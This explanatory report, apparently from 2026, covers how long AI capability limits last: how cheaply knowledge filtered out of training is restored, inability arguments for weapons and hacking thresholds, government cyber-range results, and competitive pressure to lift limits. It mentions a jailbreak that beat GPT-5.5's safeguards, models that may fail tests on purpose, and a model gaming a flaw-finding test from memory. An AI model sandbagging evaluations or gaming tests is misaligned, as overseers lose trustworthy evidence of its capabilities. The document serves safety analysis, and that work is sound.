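When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their own filtered models on the withheld biology, the models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times as long as models lasted when the team had tried to suppress their knowledge after training. It is still a short run in absolute terms, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for one costs about $50. For the largest protein model that Maiwald's team trained, full recovery cost between $47 and $79 on the most demanding task. At every model size, recovery took less than 0.5% as much data as the original training.

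The main expense may be data rather than computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology documents they used and the accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they think genuinely dangerous material might be much harder to put together. Collecting data is less of an obstacle for protein models, since most of the relevant sequences are public.

The evidence that removed knowledge is harder to restore in larger models is mixed. In the protein models, the cost of restoring it rose from about $15 at 650 million parameters to between $47 and $79 at 3 billion, roughly in proportion to size. If this trend continued, restoring it in a model with 3 trillion parameters would cost about $47,000 to $79,000, which many companies and criminal groups could afford. This estimate is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates a trend in protein models a thousandfold and applies it to language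 models.

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining, in proportion to their original training, to recover the removed knowledge. Roland and colleagues found that larger models recovered less of it, but they retrained every model on the same small amount of data, about half a million tokens. The largest models therefore got the least data relative to their size.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make it harder to restore removed knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents to make the model slightly worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed to catch up with an unfiltered model.

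| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

With suppression, the smallest model needed three times as much medical text as it did after document filtering alone, and the largest needed 20 times as much. This trend is the most encouraging sign so far that larger models may hold their limits longer. But the 2.09 million tokens the largest model needed are only 0.01% of its original training data.

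The same experiments cast doubt on whether ordinary filtering gets stronger with model size. Document filtering was no harder to undo in the largest model than in the smallest, and it damaged medical answers about equally at every size. Token filtering did get somewhat harder to undo, but the team also filtered more heavily at the largest size. Part of the disagreement with Rathi and Radford may arise because Glarou and Jaggi reported the error itself instead of converting it into computing. They also tested a narrower range of sizes.

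### Why Anthropic judged filtering a poor fit

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company preferred classifiers that screen requests and answers to filtering information about chemical and biological weapons out of training data. Wei granted that filtering's main attraction is that nobody can coax or steal dangerous knowledge from a model that doesn't have it. But removing only information directly related to these weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. Removing enough to make them truly unhelpful for weapons work would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would have made the models much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to become more brittle as models use tools to do their own research.

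The 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues reported was a drop of only 2.9 percentage points in the model's score, so their result conflicts with this account less than it seems to.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but thought it left too many questions open. He asked how much filtering had reduced knowledge of ordinary biology compared with dangerous biology, and whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or several stages of filtering. He also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with similar harmless ones, which had prevented most of the damage to ordinary biology knowledge in his own project. He wanted to know whether the tests were textbook questions or practical tasks, and whether Anthropic had run all of the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

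O'Brien had a counterexample to the claim that a filter must remove most of biology. The models in *Deep Ignorance* scored close to chance on a standard test of weapons-related knowledge but kept a roughly college-level understanding of biology. However, a model with 7 billion parameters can't do much with that understanding. A frontier model may be able to use the same facts to work out a good part of what the filter removed, in which case the filter would have to be broader.

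Wei and O'Brien also had different goals. Wei wanted to know whether filtering could make a model unhelpful even when it had tools. Anthropic can monitor that model and block its answers. O'Brien was thinking mainly of open-weight models, which lack these protections, so even an imperfect filter may be worth having for them. O'Brien suggested that companies with private weights could train a filtered model for nearly everyone and add the missing material to a second version for registered biologists. GRAM would serve the same purpose with a single model.

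Another participant in the discussion said that Anthropic had already filtered some weapons material from the training data of Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below its capability threshold, but that the model did not end up clearly below it. Anthropic's own documents support part of this account. O'Brien and colleagues cite the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, among documents in which developers mention filtering without giving details. They also quote Anthropic as saying it activated stronger protections because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain such weapons. As they describe the two documents, neither confirms that the filter was meant to keep the model below the threshold or how much effect it had.

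### Search and long reasoning

Most of the scaling results concern how well a model predicts text, which is a poor guide to what it can help someone do. Most of the words in a virology paper are ordinary English, and Roland and colleagues found that removing a module mainly harmed the model's predictions of a small number of specialised words. A model that gets only those words wrong could have a respectable average score and still be useless to a virologist, though it could also look the words up.

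O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well when given a passage that contained the answer, but they point out that the model adds little in such cases, because a person with a search engine could have found the passage without it. A model probably adds much more when the answer is scattered over twenty papers and someone has to notice that they fit together. None of the scaling studies tested a model that could search the web or work on a problem for hours.

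Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses, or from a few examples it finds with a search tool. Filtering would then get more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 600 times as many parameters as the largest model in the scaling studies, so the trend could reverse at a size well below that of the models people use.

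## How long have limits lasted in practice?

Capability limits that have ended have usually done so within six months of somebody relying on them. In some cases, a developer argued that its models lacked a dangerous skill, then could no longer say so of its next model. In others, a developer gave a skill only to selected users, and a competitor soon released something similar. Most of the evidence concerns hacking, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked, and very little concerns withheld knowledge. Moonshot announced its hacking filter for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, too recently to show how long such a filter lasts.

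### Biology in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic's safety policy included a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach it if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use such a weapon. Models well below the threshold got the standard safeguards, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which included refusal training. ASL-3 added classifiers that screen requests and answers, and stronger defences against theft of the weights. The policy required ASL-3 for models that reached the threshold and for models that Anthropic had not yet established were far enough below it.

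In February 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards not to need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for making biological weapons, and that the company expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic still didn't know whether Opus 4 needed the extra safeguards, and noted that this takes longer to determine as models get closer to a threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Opus 4 was "close enough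 that we can't rule it out".

Inability arguments still held for weaker models and higher thresholds. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, had improved less and did not come near the threshold. Anthropic also determined that Opus 4 did not need the even stricter ASL-4.

OpenAI took a similar step two months later, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer, as having reached its "High" threshold for biology. A model reaches this threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this and was acting as a precaution. In April, it had judged that its o3 model fell below the threshold. About three months after each company last said that a leading model fell below the threshold, it stopped relying on that claim.

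The models' actual inability may have lasted longer than the argument for it. In the small laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models from mid-2025 gave beginners no measurable help with the central tasks. This suggests that a developer can lose its inability argument well before its models become dangerous. The argument ends early partly by design, since the policy required Anthropic to act on uncertainty. A developer therefore needs other safeguards ready before it knows whether they are necessary, which Anthropic gave as one reason for starting early.

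### How to argue that a model can't help hackers

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could make an inability argument about cyberattacks. It starts with the easiest way a model could do serious harm, because a model that can't help with this probably can't help with anything harder. In the paper's example, someone with technical training but little knowledge of hacking wants to break into critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The developer has to show that the model would not make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice.

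The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide a string of characters in a computer system and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to reach it. To learn what score would be worrying, the developer ideally gives the same exercises to people at each skill level. Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the exercises with only a search engine, and apprentices solve 40%. The developer can then claim inability only if non-experts using the model stay below 40%.

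Testers fine-tune the model, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, and also try different prompts and give it tools such as a web browser. They test it working alone and with a person, because a skilled attacker could do better by building an automated agent around the model than by chatting with it.

Goemans and colleagues list several ways the argument could fail. Testers under commercial pressure might choose exercises the model does badly on. A government might fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws that the testers don't have. Testers can't write exercises for kinds of attack nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline quickly to cover those. That plan doesn't work for open-weight models. Models also increasingly suspect they are being tested, which weakens the evidence further because a model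 could fail on purpose.

Even if none of this goes wrong, the argument works only while the model fails the exercises. Once a model solves nearly all of them, the test is saturated, and the developer can no longer use it as evidence that the model couldn't bring down a power grid. A high score doesn't prove that the model could, since real systems may have defences that the exercises lack.

Writing harder exercises only partly solves this. If the model passes the apprentice exercises but fails the expert ones, the developer can argue that the model would not turn an apprentice into an expert. The original claim, about the non-expert and the power grid, is still unsupported.

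### Passing the hacking tests

In their template, Goemans and colleagues suggested taking some of the exercises from Cybench, a public collection. In autumn 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 74% of the Cybench exercises in tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. Claude Mythos Preview solved all of them on the first attempt, according to Rathod's (2026) summary of the safety report Anthropic published in April 2026. By then, 17 months after the template came out, Cybench was no longer useful for an inability argument about the best models.

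OpenAI had already stopped relying on its models' inability in cybersecurity. In December 2025 it judged that its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex fell below its High threshold for that field. In February 2026 it treated the next version, GPT-5.3-Codex, as having reached that threshold, again as a precaution.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how long each of its cyber exercises would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses these estimates to measure the length of exercise a model can solve 80% of the time. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per exercise to keep results comparable over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached 16 minutes on this measure. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late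 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

At one doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years. But by May 2026, less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview could reliably solve all six of AISI's exercises that would take an expert eight hours or more. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the speed of progress, because six exercises are very few and Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best models for hacking. However, the longest exercise would take an expert only 12 hours, so AISI could no longer measure how much further the best models could go. Without the token limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a figure.

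AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out an entire attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, and at the end of April no model had completed it. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had done so in three of ten attempts, so this limit ended within weeks and without the release of a new model.

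AISI then spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI staff did not plant a route for the attacker to find and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

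AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra solved the range in every run it completed. This jump in complete successes resembles the sudden change in the example of the ten missing steps.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders watched the network. AISI also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

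These are good reasons to doubt that the models could do the same to a well-run bank. But they do little to support an inability argument, because a developer making one has to show that the models would fail. The models also ran experiments and devised new techniques during the attack. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues still called it speculative that future models might lead to new kinds of attack.

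### How far behind are open-weight models?

Restricting a model that is good at hacking protects people only until other developers catch up, especially those who release open-weight models.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measures this catch-up time. AISI gave each open and closed model five attempts at each of the same 70 exercises. A technical non-expert could typically solve the 18 easiest, and the 8 hardest would need an expert with at least ten years of experience. For each open model, AISI looked for a closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between their release dates.

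GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and this four-month gap was similar at every level of difficulty. On The Last Ones, averaged over ten runs per model, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of nearly seven months. AISI therefore concluded that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

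The upper figure is less certain, because AISI has few ranges. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the exercises but did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before V4-Pro. A model can also stall in a range because it loses track of a long plan, even if it can carry out the next step.

CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6, and its overall abilities comparable to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. So GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

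It is less clear that the gap is shrinking. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of general ability. Its *Open-weight models* reports that the best open models trailed on this index by about three months on average in an October 2025 estimate, and by four months in an estimate for early 2026. It also reports a gap of about seven months on a test of understanding how to assemble IKEA furniture. The change from three months to four is too small to show a trend, but it does not support the idea that open models are catching up in general.

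These measurements also show only which older closed model an open model has matched, not how long open models will take to match the best closed model available today. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. AISI says its July figure doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

### Catching up with Mythos Preview

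Mythos Preview is a good test case because Anthropic chose not to release it to the public. The company announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could fix weaknesses in their software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the main reasons for limiting access was the model's skill at turning software flaws into working attacks, known as exploits.

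The first match for Mythos Preview came 23 days later, on 30 April, when the AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had solved 71.4% of AISI's expert exercises, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. It was already generally available (Willison, 2026). OpenAI had added safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's testers found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

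OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.5 in 23 days, so the two companies must have been developing models with similar skills at the same time. GPT-5.5 also did not fully match Mythos Preview. In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in three.

Open models took longer, and how long depended on the skill. By June, GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as Mythos Preview at finding software flaws, according to Sivesind (2026) in *Alert*, although AISI had placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on its broader set of exercises. Finding a flaw is only the first part of an attack, so Goemans and colleagues test finding and exploiting flaws separately.

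Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was much further behind at exploiting flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

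Even so, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. Three months earlier, no model was known to have finished it. One success in ten is much worse than six in ten, but the difference may matter little to an attacker who can try again. On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders, whereas The Last Ones has no penalty for setting off alarms.

Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model on 14 August. It delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When Anthropic later ran GLM-5.3 on the same set of browser flaws, the model produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). So after less than five months,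 an open model came close to Mythos Preview on the skill that had most worried Anthropic.

Closed models had improved in the meantime. In June, Anthropic had released Mythos 5, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes as a modest improvement on hacking tests. Z.ai's own figures, in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, show GLM-5.3 scoring 84.5% at finding flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. On the browser test, which gives partial credit, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a separate six-hour test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

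Two other estimates also put GLM-5.3 further behind closed models than the comparison with Mythos Preview suggests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 realistic multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the company had first seen similar progress in a closed model, GPT-5.2, about eight months earlier.

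Scores for finding flaws may also overstate how well a model can find new ones. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes how Irregular planted flaws in public code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no clean original to compare against. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it isn't clear that the problem makes open models look closer to closed models than they are.

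The gap seems to widen on longer attacks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in *Import AI 465* that open models can look strong on tests but generalise less well. Anthropic competes with the makers of these models, but AISI's results are consistent with his view. A developer estimating how long a restriction will keep a skill scarce should therefore assess that specific skill, preferably on complete attacks.

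### What a capability costs

A limit can also end because AI gets cheaper to use. A model that fails with a budget of 2.5 million tokens may succeed with 100 million, and AISI found that performance on its ranges would probably keep improving with even larger budgets. Someone who can't afford the longer run is limited in much the same way as someone whose model lacks the skill. In "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

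At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two years. The $100,000 search that found the weakness in HAWK would cost about $600 in two years. But Epoch AI's estimate comes from benchmark scores, and the cost of long research projects may fall more slowly.

Prices for hacking have sometimes fallen faster than 13-fold a year. On exercises that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per exercise and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later, cost $0.28. That is a 45-fold drop, while a 13-fold yearly decline would give roughly a threefold drop over five months. However, exercises that both models always solve are likely to be the easier ones, and Opus 4.5 was not necessarily the cheapest closed model that could solve them. The gap was smaller on The Last Ones, where a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $46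 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far.

A developer that restricts its best model can't stop people from getting the same skill more cheaply elsewhere. Catch-up time measures how long it takes before someone can buy or download the skill, and the cost trend suggests how soon a hobbyist could afford to use it heavily.

### Hacking as a by-product

AISI has suggested that models may be getting better at hacking as a by-product of general progress. On this view, hacking depends largely on reading code, writing programs and keeping to a long plan, and developers are working hard on all three for commercial reasons. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports this as part of a broader trend, though AISI put it more cautiously and said further gains could come quickly if the suggestion is right.

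Some of the evidence is consistent with hacking skill growing out of general software skill. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of ordinary software tasks that models can complete. AISI calculates that this length has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own figure of 4.7 months for hacking. Two companies also reached similar hacking skills in the same month. But developers may have trained their models on hacking as well as on software, which would also make both skills improve together.

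Z.ai called GLM-5.3's hacking abilities emergent, but Axios reports that the company trained the model specifically for hacking. Moonshot removed dedicated hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and the model kept most of its hacking skill. This suggests that much of the skill can emerge without dedicated training, though some of it may still have come from web text about hacking.

If hacking ability is mostly a by-product of other skills, a developer can't limit it for long without making the model worse at programming or working independently, which are among the main things customers pay for. Competitors would also catch up in hacking without trying to, because improving a model's programming would improve its hacking too. This applies less to laboratory biology, where general skill can't replace experiments. AISI warns that its catch-up times for hacking don't carry over to other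 capabilities, and there is no comparable measurement for biology.

### The dates together

The table combines two kinds of interval. Where a model outgrew its limit, the interval starts with the last statement that a model lacked the skill, or with a test that someone hoped would show this. The three months for biological weapons is therefore roughly how long Anthropic's last reassurance about a leading model still applied to its newest one. The limit itself lasted longer, since models had been unable to help with these weapons for years before February 2025. The interval also depends on how often a company releases models, because a company that releases one every three months can't easily discover a change sooner.

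If another developer matched a restricted skill, the count starts on the date Anthropic announced the restricted model. This is a closer measure of how long the restriction kept the skill scarce, although Anthropic had the model before announcing it.

The record is also biased towards short intervals. People are less likely to write about limits that still hold, such as the one in the last row, and the record can show only how long those limits have lasted so far.

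| Capability | Limit stated or imposed | Outgrown or matched | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping novices with biological and similar weapons (Anthropic) | February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | May 2025, not ruled out for Claude Opus 4 | 3 |
| Helping novices with biological threats (OpenAI) | April 2025, o3 | July 2025, not ruled out for ChatGPT Agent | 3 |
| OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity | December 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex | February 2026, not ruled out for GPT-5.3-Codex | Under 2 |
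| Solving all of Cybench | November 2024, proposed as a test of inability | April 2026, Mythos Preview | 17 |
| Completing Cooling Tower | End of April 2026, no model had done it | May 2026, newer version of Mythos Preview | About 1 or less |
| Completing Zero Energy | Late 2026, first use of the range | The same test, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 |
| AISI's expert hacking exercises, at Mythos Preview's level | April 2026, restricted access | April 2026, GPT-5.5 | Under 1 |
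| Finding software flaws, at roughly Mythos Preview's level | April 2026, restricted access | June 2026, GLM-5.2 (open) | 2 |
| Completing The Last Ones at least once | April 2026, restricted access | July 2026, Kimi K3 (open) | 3 |
| Building browser exploits, at nearly Mythos Preview's level | April 2026, restricted access | August 2026, GLM-5.3 (open) | 4 to 5 |
| Building browser exploits, at Mythos 5's level | June 2026, release of Mythos 5 | Not matched by GLM-5.3 in August 2026 | More than 2 |

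## Do competition and profit lead developers to lift limits?

A developer can end a limit that still works by training the missing skill back in or by dropping the limit from its next model, and competition gives it a reason to do so. In 2026 Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow it down relative to less careful rivals, and the US president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models after it refused to drop restrictions on their use. Still, Anthropic did refuse, OpenAI held back a model that did badly in safety tests, and Moonshot gave up some of its model's hacking skill. So far developers have made modest sacrifices on their own and have asked for larger ones to be required of all developers.

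### Why a limited system earns less

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is an early statement of the economic argument. It compares tool AIs, which give information and leave every action to people, with agent AIs, which act for themselves. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it proposes a route and a person drives. Holden Karnofsky, whom Gwern quotes, had suggested that even very capable AI could remain a tool and be far safer for it. Keeping a system a tool is a capability limit, since the system cannot act on its own. Gwern expected agents to push tools out of the market.

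One reason to remove human approval is speed. If a person's approval takes up half the time of a financial trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the trade's speed. As the program gets faster, the person causes a larger share of the remaining delay, so removing them saves proportionally more time. The person may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", people and programs play as teams, and at first the people chose most of the moves. By around 2007, Gwern writes, more and more victories came from exploiting the human partner's mistakes.

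Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to study, run experiments and decide how long to think. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions. So, given enough data to learn when acting helps, it never has to do worse than a tool, and it often does better.

The market has mostly developed as Gwern expected. According to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic overtook OpenAI thanks to growth that came with Claude Code, an agent that writes software. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, likewise explains that companies build agents because doing so makes business sense and users want them.

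The same reasoning applies to withheld knowledge, but less strongly. A model that knows about bees can do everything an otherwise identical model can do and also serve beekeepers, so whoever lifts the limit gains the beekeepers' business. The value of that business depends on how many beekeepers there are. Nearly every customer can use an agent, but very few legitimate customers need to know how to grow a dangerous virus. A filter that removed only that knowledge would lose a developer little business, while one that removed half of biology would lose it a lot, which was part of Wei's complaint about filtering at Anthropic. Hacking is an awkward case because so much of it overlaps with ordinary programming.

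Gwern allowed that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the spread of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

### Two developers and one limit

Suppose companies A and B sell similar models and have both left out a skill that customers would pay for. The invented figures below show each company's yearly profit in billions of dollars.

| | B keeps the limit | B lifts the limit |
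|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 13 |
| **A lifts the limit** | A 13, B 4 | A 8, B 8 |

If B keeps the limit, A makes 3 more by lifting it. If B lifts it, A makes 4 more by lifting it too. So A should lift the limit whatever B does, and B should do the same. They end up with 8 each, although they could have had 10 each if both had kept the limit. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

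Suppose that lifting the limit also has an expected cost for the company. If the cost is below 3, each company still does best to lift the limit. If it is above 4, each does best to keep the limit, whatever the other does. Between 3 and 4, each does best to copy the other, so the outcome is stable if both keep the limit or both lift it. At a cost of 3.5, for example, A would make 9.5 by lifting the limit alone, less than the 10 it makes when both keep it. If B lifted the limit, A would make 4.5 by following and only 4 by keeping it.

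Liability could impose this cost if courts made developers pay for the harm their models do. A 1% yearly chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage has an expected cost of $10 billion, easily enough to deter both companies. But a company worth $200 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $2 billion and it lifts the limit anyway. Compulsory insurance would normally close this gap. But *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

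A regulator could impose a fine of the right size on both companies, provided someone can tell whether a limit is still in place. Customers who want safety could have the same effect by leaving a company that lifts its limit, which would reduce the 13.

Reputation is a less reliable incentive to keep limits than it seems. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. If so, A would suffer for B's accident even if A had kept its own limit. A therefore has a good reason to want rules for B, but only a weak reason to keep its own limit when B has none.

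### What Anthropic told investors

Companies rarely publish the disadvantages of their safeguards, but Anthropic had to list the risks to its business when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, one of those risks was that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept fewer safety restrictions.

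According to the same article, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, which helps to explain the worry. A six-month delay would have cost Anthropic less than 80% of its revenue, because many customers would have kept using the older models. But they would have had less reason to stay if a rival had released something better, and customers can move quickly. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open-weight models' share of text traffic rose from 13% in April 2026 to more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so the customers who pay the most were slower to leave or had no good substitute.

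Enforcing rules by turning customers away can also cost a developer billions of dollars. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules or commercial terms. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion. Anthropic keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them. The figure covers every kind of violation, many of which presumably have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, and it concerns rules rather than capability limits.

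Safety work also competes with developers' other work for money and computing. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, in a September draft of the document. Anthropic had separately said that safety took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July.

All of this deserves somewhat less weight because lawyers write the risk section of a share filing to protect the company from lawsuits, so they include almost anything that could go wrong. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, a finance professor says that sprawling lists are common. A warning that safeguards might hurt sales is not evidence that the company will weaken them.

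Anthropic's actions in the same months are better evidence. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's caveat that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

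Amodei's call and Anthropic's behaviour are consistent if we read the call as a proposal for the whole industry. The commentator Zvi reads the filing this way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. On his reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but will slow down further only if the rest of the industry does. He also takes the company's core plan to be using its models to build better models, and says the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. Company A in the table would behave the same way if it preferred 10 each to 8 each but did not trust B.

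### A customer that wanted restrictions gone

In February 2026 a customer, the US Defense Department, pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused because this would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

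The courts have disagreed about the designation. Zvi's *AI #162* reports that a judge issued a preliminary injunction in Anthropic's favour on 26 March. Nolan reports that in August the district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could harm its reputation whatever the outcome, and that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere.

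The economic argument correctly predicts the pressure on Anthropic to lift its restrictions but not the outcome, since Anthropic kept them and still went on to sell shares at a very high price. However, the department can buy from another developer, and then Anthropic's restrictions no longer affect what the department does with AI.

These restrictions were rules about use, which a developer can drop by signing a different contract. If the model had lacked the skill, the department would have had to wait for Anthropic to train it in. A capability limit may therefore be harder to negotiate away, but probably only slightly, since researchers have easily restored filtered knowledge in small models.

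### Developers that held back

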